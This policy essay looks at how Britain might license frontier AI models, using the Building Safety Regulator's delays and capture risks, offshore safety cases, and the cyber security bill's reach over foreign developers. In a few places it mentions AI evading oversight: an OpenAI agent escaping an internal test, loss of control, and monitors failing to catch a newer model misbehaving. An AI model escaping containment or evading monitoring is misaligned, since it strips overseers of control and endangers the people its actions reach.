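Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, burned on 14 June 2017, killing 72 people. The inquiry found that the old system had often let builders choose who checked their work, which gave the checkers a commercial reason to be lenient. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which gave the job to a new Building Safety Regulator inside HSE. A high-rise project must now pass "gateway 2" before construction starts and "gateway 3" before anyone moves in. The legal limit for a gateway 2 decision is 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one, according to the Lords debate in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026).

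By October 2025 the median wait at gateway 2 was 43 weeks, and 48 in London. Andy Roe, a former firefighter whom the government brought in to chair the regulator, gave these figures in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). Roe said "a process was designed in good faith that does not work". For each application, the regulator allowed itself six of the 12 weeks to assemble a team of fire engineers, structural engineers and building inspectors. It did not control these people, who worked for local authorities or private firms and had other projects. Only the most qualified inspectors could do the work. Britain had about 650 of them, 200 of whom were in management.

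Builders caused some of the delay. Some could not show how they had designed their building to avoid collapse, and some sent computer models in which smoke entered the fire exits. But the regulator had given them little guidance on what a good application looked like. It also had to approve minor works, including some domestic renovations. In late June 2026, internal works made up 952 of the 1,505 applications in progress, according to the Building Safety Regulator (2026).

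The regulator's main remedy was a central unit for new buildings, set up in August 2025 with specialists it controlled. It also sent batches of applications to engineering firms, which returned a full assessment in a median of four weeks, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *BSR gateway 2 approvals rise to 71%* (2026). It published more guidance, and it plans to approve buildings in stages so that builders can start work before they finish designing features that do not affect safety. The government provided £70 million to ease the shortage of skilled staff and moved the regulator out of HSE into a separate body.

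Decisions became much faster. The median for new buildings had fallen to 22 weeks by the end of August 2026, Housing Today (2026) reported, and to 20 weeks in the period to 1 November, still well over the 12-week limit, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). Decisions on replacing dangerous cladding and similar work took 32 weeks, and those on refurbishment took 30. The target for Gateway 3 decisions is eight weeks, but the quickest of the nine made in the period to 5 October took 16, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026).

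The number of gateway 2 applications in progress rose from 1,505 in late June to 1,706 in early October, even though the regulator was making decisions faster. Part of the increase came from developers who wanted to apply before a new building levy took effect on 1 October. The regulator received 17 applications for new high-rise buildings in July, 64 in September and six in October. AI developers might also apply in bursts, for example when a rival was about to release a model, and a regulator staffed for the average month would then fall behind.

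The quality of the regulator's decisions is harder to judge. Its approval rate for new buildings rose from 39 per cent in August 2025 to 95 per cent in the latest figures. Better applications could explain the rise, but so could pressure on assessors to approve. The rate also leaves out applications that the regulator returned as invalid or that builders withdrew. Between April and June 2026 the regulator approved 33 new buildings and rejected four, an approval rate of 89 per cent. Including the 17 applications that were invalid or withdrawn lowers the rate to 61 per cent. No new building that passed gateway 2 has yet reached gateway 3, so there are no finished buildings to judge by.

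The delays put people at risk as well as causing economic harm, because residents had to live with dangerous cladding for longer. An AI regulator could do similar harm by holding up a model that hospitals and banks need for finding weaknesses in their software. Parliament could prevent such delays by letting a developer go ahead if the regulator missed its deadline, as the law already does for offshore wells. But an overloaded regulator would then let through models that nobody had properly examined. For the most capable models, it would be safer to make developers wait for a decision and to give the regulator enough staff to keep most waits short.

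### Money

Paying for assessors should be the easiest problem to solve. HSE recovers the cost of some of its inspections and investigations from the companies involved, and COMAH operators pay for all the staff time spent supervising their sites. At £200,000 a year each, including overheads, the 54 assessors in the middle estimate would cost £10.8 million, or £720,000 for each of the 15 models, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer spends on computing. Charging by the hour would also give developers a reason to submit good cases, because poor ones would take longer to assess and so cost more. The Building Safety Regulator has found that well-prepared applications go through about 50 per cent faster than poor ones.

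AISI tests models only by agreement, so it cannot charge developers and depends on public money. Just before the October 2026 Budget, the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This was part of a package of about £600 million, mostly for defending against threats from AI. The largest share went to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (Collins, 2026, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*).

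£120 million would pay for 54 assessors at £200,000 a year each for 11 years. AISI will need much of it for research and testing, but a lack of money is not what stops Britain from having an AI regulator. More money wouldn't quickly produce better methods, though. In its November letter to the prime minister, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI said that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". With more assessors, a regulator would find the flaws in a safety case sooner, but developers might still be unable to fix them.

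### Independence

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. It seldom involves bribery. Officials may adopt the industry's view of problems, hope to work for it later, or depend on it for information. The Department of Energy raised the same worry before the Piper Alpha disaster because it was responsible for both offshore safety and oil and gas production.

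An AI regulator would be at risk of capture, partly because few people understand frontier models and developers want to hire them. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, chairs ARIA, the government's agency for funding ambitious research. By September 2026 he had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to stay at ARIA. That month, in a House of Commons letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal. ARIA is not a regulator, but a regulator would recruit from the same small group of people.

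A developer that spends billions on computing can easily outbid the civil service for a good evaluator, and an evaluator who hopes for such an offer has a reason not to antagonise developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AISI's work has depended on its access to talent, which the government must protect. Higher pay would help. The government could also bar assessors, for a year or two after they leave, from joining a company they have supervised. That would reduce the conflict of interest but deter some good candidates.

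Developers also give the government money and services. OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI act as intended, and Microsoft is supporting it too, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the government's biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These contributions are useful and support research that might otherwise not happen, but if AISI became a regulator, it would have to decide whether to refuse permission to a company that was paying for some of its work. Statutory fees are better, because a company has to pay them whatever the regulator decides.

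An assessor's most serious dependence is on the developer's own tests, because an assessor who sees only the safety case may never learn of an unfavourable result. The people who reviewed DeepMind's case recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how a model could cause severe harm, then compare their findings with the developer's analysis. They also want developers to hand over the engineering documents behind the case, such as the hazard analysis, which a company can refuse to do under a voluntary system.

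One remedy, raised by both Burnham and Amodei, is to embed evaluators in the companies. Embedded evaluators could see failed tests as well as successful ones, and could start work on a model long before the company submitted its case. The risk is that, after a year of working alongside the developer's staff, they start to think like them. ONR worries about a milder version of this when its inspectors engage too early or too often.

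HSE's division of labour could help. Embedded evaluators could write the technical assessments, while someone who had never worked at the company signed the decision. If the two disagreed, the regulator could use a procedure like the one in HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2023), in which an operations manager with no part in the case chooses a panel and then makes the decision. The panel must include at least a team leader and a topic specialist who are sufficiently independent of the case. The regulator could also move its evaluators between companies every year or so, though they would need time to learn how each new company works.

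Independence from ministers matters too. When the government moved the Building Safety Regulator out of HSE, a peer asked whether bringing it closer to ministers would weaken its independence. Samantha Dixon, the building safety minister, replied that the regulator's independence was in the Act and that ministers could not override it. But the government wants 1.5 million new homes during this Parliament, and the regulator's leaders talk about speed as well as safety. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to work quickly if it answered to ministers who were counting on AI for economic growth, even if they never told it what to decide.

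### Ways to shorten the review

Early engagement is the simplest way to save time. An AI regulator could do most of its work before the formal request, as ONR did for the reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C. It could choose its tests while a model was still in training and agree in advance what a complete submission had to contain. It could also use "exemplars", as HSE did for the first wave of offshore cases. HSE agreed with the industry on 61 priority cases, including at least one from each operator, so that its comments on them could help companies write and revise the rest, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* (1994). Five or six exemplars would cover the leading AI developers.

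Standing safety cases would save more time. An offshore operator keeps one case for each installation and revises it as circumstances change. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* says the people who periodically review the case should be qualified and reasonably objective. An AI company could likewise keep one case for its security, monitoring and management, and add a shorter one for each model.

Suppose that eight of the 12 person-months in the middle estimate went on matters that seldom change, and that the 15 models came from five developers. Each year the regulator would spend 5 × 8 = 40 person-months on the standing cases and 45 × 4 = 180 on the individual decisions. The total of 220 person-months would require 22 assessors instead of 54. This reduction would disappear if each new model made the standing case out of date. A monitoring system that could catch one model misbehaving might fail to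 catch its successor, so that part of the case would have to be reopened after a large jump in ability. Revisions can also pile up until the document is hard to use, which is a common complaint about offshore cases.

Accredited outside verifiers could take on some of the work. In the Building Safety Regulator's batches, private firms returned assessments in weeks and the regulator kept the final decision, but builders still waited about 20 weeks or more for an answer. Verifiers who depend on developers for their next contract would have the same reason to be lenient as building checkers had before Grenfell. The regulator should therefore choose the verifier and charge the developer. It would still have to compete with verifiers and developers for the same few specialists.

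## Whether a British regime could bind foreign developers

Even a well-staffed regulator can assess only the companies within its reach. Inspectors can visit a chemical works in Britain, and a court can punish the people who run it. Developers build most frontier models in the United States and China, and British customers use them over the internet, often while the models run on servers in another country.

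### The risk of losing access

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on BBC One on 6 December 2026 that dealing with AI risks was "not as easy" as passing a law to make them go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) gives his reasons. He said that much of the race was between the United States and China, that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain could lose access to the leading models if it legally required independent testing before release. He thought that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

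The objection is strongest for hacking. If Britain required approval and a developer withdrew its model, British hospitals and banks could not use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives an example of what defenders could lose. In October, OpenAI's tools helped find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs 70 per cent of websites. Constantin reports that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

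Research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, provides some evidence on how often rules keep models away. It found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no frontier AI statute, so its 7 per cent must have other causes. The EU's AI Act may explain some of the extra four points, a small effect. But the European Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and those rules do not require approval before release. The EU is also a much bigger market than Britain, so developers have more reason to accept its demands.

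A developer's income in Britain gives another way to judge its threat to leave. Suppose it earns £1 billion a year there, and a new model would raise that by 20 per cent. A 12-week review would cost it 12/52 of the extra £200 million, or about £46 million, while leaving would cost it the £1 billion. It would therefore do better to stay and keep selling its older models while it waits. On these figures, Britain would more often get models late than not at all, though a 12-week delay could still hurt defenders.

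However, a company under pressure from the White House, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in September over AISI's access, might not care much about its British sales. Reynolds's warning is more convincing as a point about Washington than about the companies.

According to Constantin, Liam Byrne, whose committee asked for legislation, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is a good answer to the complaint that there would be nobody to regulate, because Britain could regulate any company selling to British customers, as it already does for cars and medicines made abroad. A company could still decide to stop selling in Britain.

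### Drilling rigs and importers

The closest comparison in major-hazard law is the mobile drilling rig. A rig that arrives in the North Sea may have been built in Asia and have spent years drilling off Africa. Its owner must still send the regulator a safety case at least three months before moving it in UK waters to operate there, and must wait for acceptance. The regulator can ask how the shipyard built the rig, and refuse the rig if the answers are poor, even though Britain did not supervise the shipyard.

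Britain has lost at least one rig because of the rule, when the owner gave up on its safety case in the 1990s. Nobody treated this as a reason to abolish safety cases. But losing a frontier AI developer would matter more, because only a few companies build frontier models, whereas oil companies could hire another rig.

Inspectors can also see a rig arrive, whereas a model can stay on a server in Oregon while a solicitor in Leeds uses it. The regulator would therefore have to control the model's sale. This is feasible because developers already release models in some countries and not others, as the figures on delays show. Some individuals would get round the restriction by disguising their location, but banks and hospitals would be much less likely to, since they sign contracts and have auditors.

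The duties that section 6 of the 1974 Act already places on importers offer another precedent. Importers are a sensible target because British inspectors can reach them when they cannot reach the factory. Section 6 would need new wording to apply to AI, because it covers articles and substances, and it is doubtful whether a model that runs abroad and answers requests from Britain is an article, or whether anybody imports it.

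Parliament could instead put the duty on whoever first offers a model to customers in Britain, including a cloud company that resells it. An importer of power tools can take one apart and test it, but a reseller has no comparable way to check a frontier model. Its duty would therefore have to be a simple ban on selling an upper-tier model until the regulator has accepted the developer's safety case.

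### What a rule on sale would miss

Marram, the invented company whose model went through a complete permission regime, was based in Leeds. The table shows how much of that regime would remain if Marram were based in Seattle.

| Stage | Marram in Leeds | Marram in Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Regulator comments on the plan | No power over training |
| Internal deployment | Needs consent | Needs consent only for use by staff in Britain |
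| Limited release | Needs consent for all 40 organisations | Needs consent for the British ones |
| General release | Needs consent | Needs consent to sell in Britain |
| Release of weights | Needs consent | Regulator cannot stop publication, but can restrict British companies that host or sell the model |
| Order to stop | Covers the whole service | Covers service to British customers |

The regulator could still gain some indirect influence over training and internal use by refusing any safety case that did not explain what data Marram had trained the model on and how its staff had used the model before release. Marram would then have a reason to keep good records in Seattle. But by the time the regulator saw the safety case, the model would already have been trained on the papers on making viruses spread.

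The regulator would also hear too late about accidents in the laboratory. An agent that escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, could attack a British hospital even if its developer had never sold the model in Britain. British law could cover some internal use, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and American developers have offices there. But companies could move the work if British rules were much stricter than California's.

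Published weights are the largest gap in such a regime. Britain could make it an offence for a British company to build a product on an unapproved model, but anyone can download a copy from a foreign website, and criminals would ignore the law. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a British rule on sale would mostly delay British attackers' access to similar capabilities. The rule would still protect people from dangerous products sold by legitimate companies, which supply most of the AI products people use.

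### The clause on AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While Reynolds was arguing against a national law on frontier AI, Parliament was close to passing a bill that covers companies abroad. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the 2018 rules that protect essential services, such as hospitals and energy supplies, from cyber attacks. Travers Smith's briefing *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the companies it adds to those rules, including data centre operators, are covered if they provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are based.

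Regulated organisations would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Qualifying incidents would include significant security breaches that had not yet interrupted a service.

It was not clear at first whether any of this covered AI developers. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed an amendment to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* to find out whether the term "relevant digital service" included large language models and AI agents. Two other peers, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones, wanted regulators to be able to deal with suppliers further back in the chain, and their explanatory note refers to dependencies "beyond immediate contractual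 suppliers". Limiting regulators to immediate suppliers would matter a great deal for AI, because a hospital may buy a British firm's software that runs on an American model.

Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons on 12 October, that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. He promised to consider how the bill could protect essential services from new threats. The Cabinet Office said these threats included loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight.

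The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly, as a power that would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, inspect them, test their systems, require them to test their models, and sanction those that refused. On the same reading, a developer could come into scope as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model, even if the model was open-weight.

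Both accounts could be right, since a power can be wider than the purpose ministers announce for it. Secondary legislation will determine how much of the power they use. Smith's description of how developers come into scope also suggests a limit. A developer is covered because an essential service depends on its model, so the power would not obviously reach a model that only consumers used, or one still in a laboratory abroad. An open-weight developer might have no contracts or revenue in Britain, in which case sanctions would have little effect on it.

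The clause would not create a permission regime, because neither account mentions developers having to wait for approval. Its powers look more like inspectors' powers at a COMAH site, but without the requirement for a safety report. It could still give Britain a legal right to test some foreign models, which the Commons business committee found it lacked. It would also modestly test Reynolds's prediction, since developers would have to decide whether to keep supplying British utilities under a law that lets officials inspect their models.

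Smith complains that Parliament had little time to examine the clause, and the dates support this. According to UK Parliament, the Commons passed the bill on 16 June and the Lords finished committee stage on 3 September, more than six weeks before the government tabled the clause. The Lords committee that checks powers delegated to ministers had reported on the bill in July. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. It cannot become law until both houses agree on the text.

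### Recognising other countries' decisions

A foreign developer would object less to a British safety case if the same document satisfied other regulators. Britain does something like this for medicines. Since January 2024, its medicines regulator has offered a faster route for drugs that a trusted foreign regulator, such as the American one, has already approved. The British regulator still makes its own decision, so the arrangement needed no treaty.

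No foreign regulator yet issues an approval for AI that Britain could rely on. None of the American bills that would create a regulator has become law, and the EU can inspect general-purpose models but does not approve them before release. American officials test new models, but a test result is only evidence for a decision about safety. Britain would also need its own regulator to act on a foreign assessment.

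The countries would then have to agree on what they were assessing. The outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had to choose their own definition of severe harm. If one regulator set the threshold at 100 deaths and another at 1,000, they could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. The countries would also need a shared rule on material changes to a model, so that Britain did not rely on an American decision about a version that the developer had since retrained.

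Regulators would have to exchange confidential evidence too. Telecompaper reports that the government plans to use the cyber bill to limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A similar limit on sharing safety cases would allow mutual recognition with the United States and the EU but not with China, where a shared assessment would probably be hardest to trust anyway.

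The greatest danger is relying on a foreign regulator that has not thoroughly assessed the system itself. Other countries' aviation authorities largely relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and American officials had left much of the assessment to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the European regulator then carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An agreement on AI should therefore let each country read the full safety case, send assessors to join the review, and withdraw recognition at once if it loses confidence.

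### The 2027 G20 presidency

Britain hopes to make progress on this through the G20, which includes the United States, China and the EU. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said in September that AI would top the agenda of the British presidency. He told MPs on 30 November, in the session that Byrne transcribed, that the UK would take over the presidency at the Miami summit and then start convening other countries. He spoke of "global guardrails" and did not claim that everyone must adopt a British approach.

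Others were pressing for the same thing. In the week before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, and King Charles hosted a summit that produced principles named after Dumfries House, Constantin reports. The G20 has the right members for an agreement on frontier AI, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so any promise made there would still depend on national law.

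That leaves Britain in a weak negotiating position. Burnham will be asking other governments to accept independent verification of developers' claims while his own business secretary does not want to make it a legal duty at home. Passing a law first might annoy the White House just when ministers need its cooperation, but the White House restricted AISI's access without any British law to object to. Even without a binding treaty, the presidency could produce a common definition of severe harm and a common form for reporting incidents. Regulators would need both before they could rely on one another's decisions.
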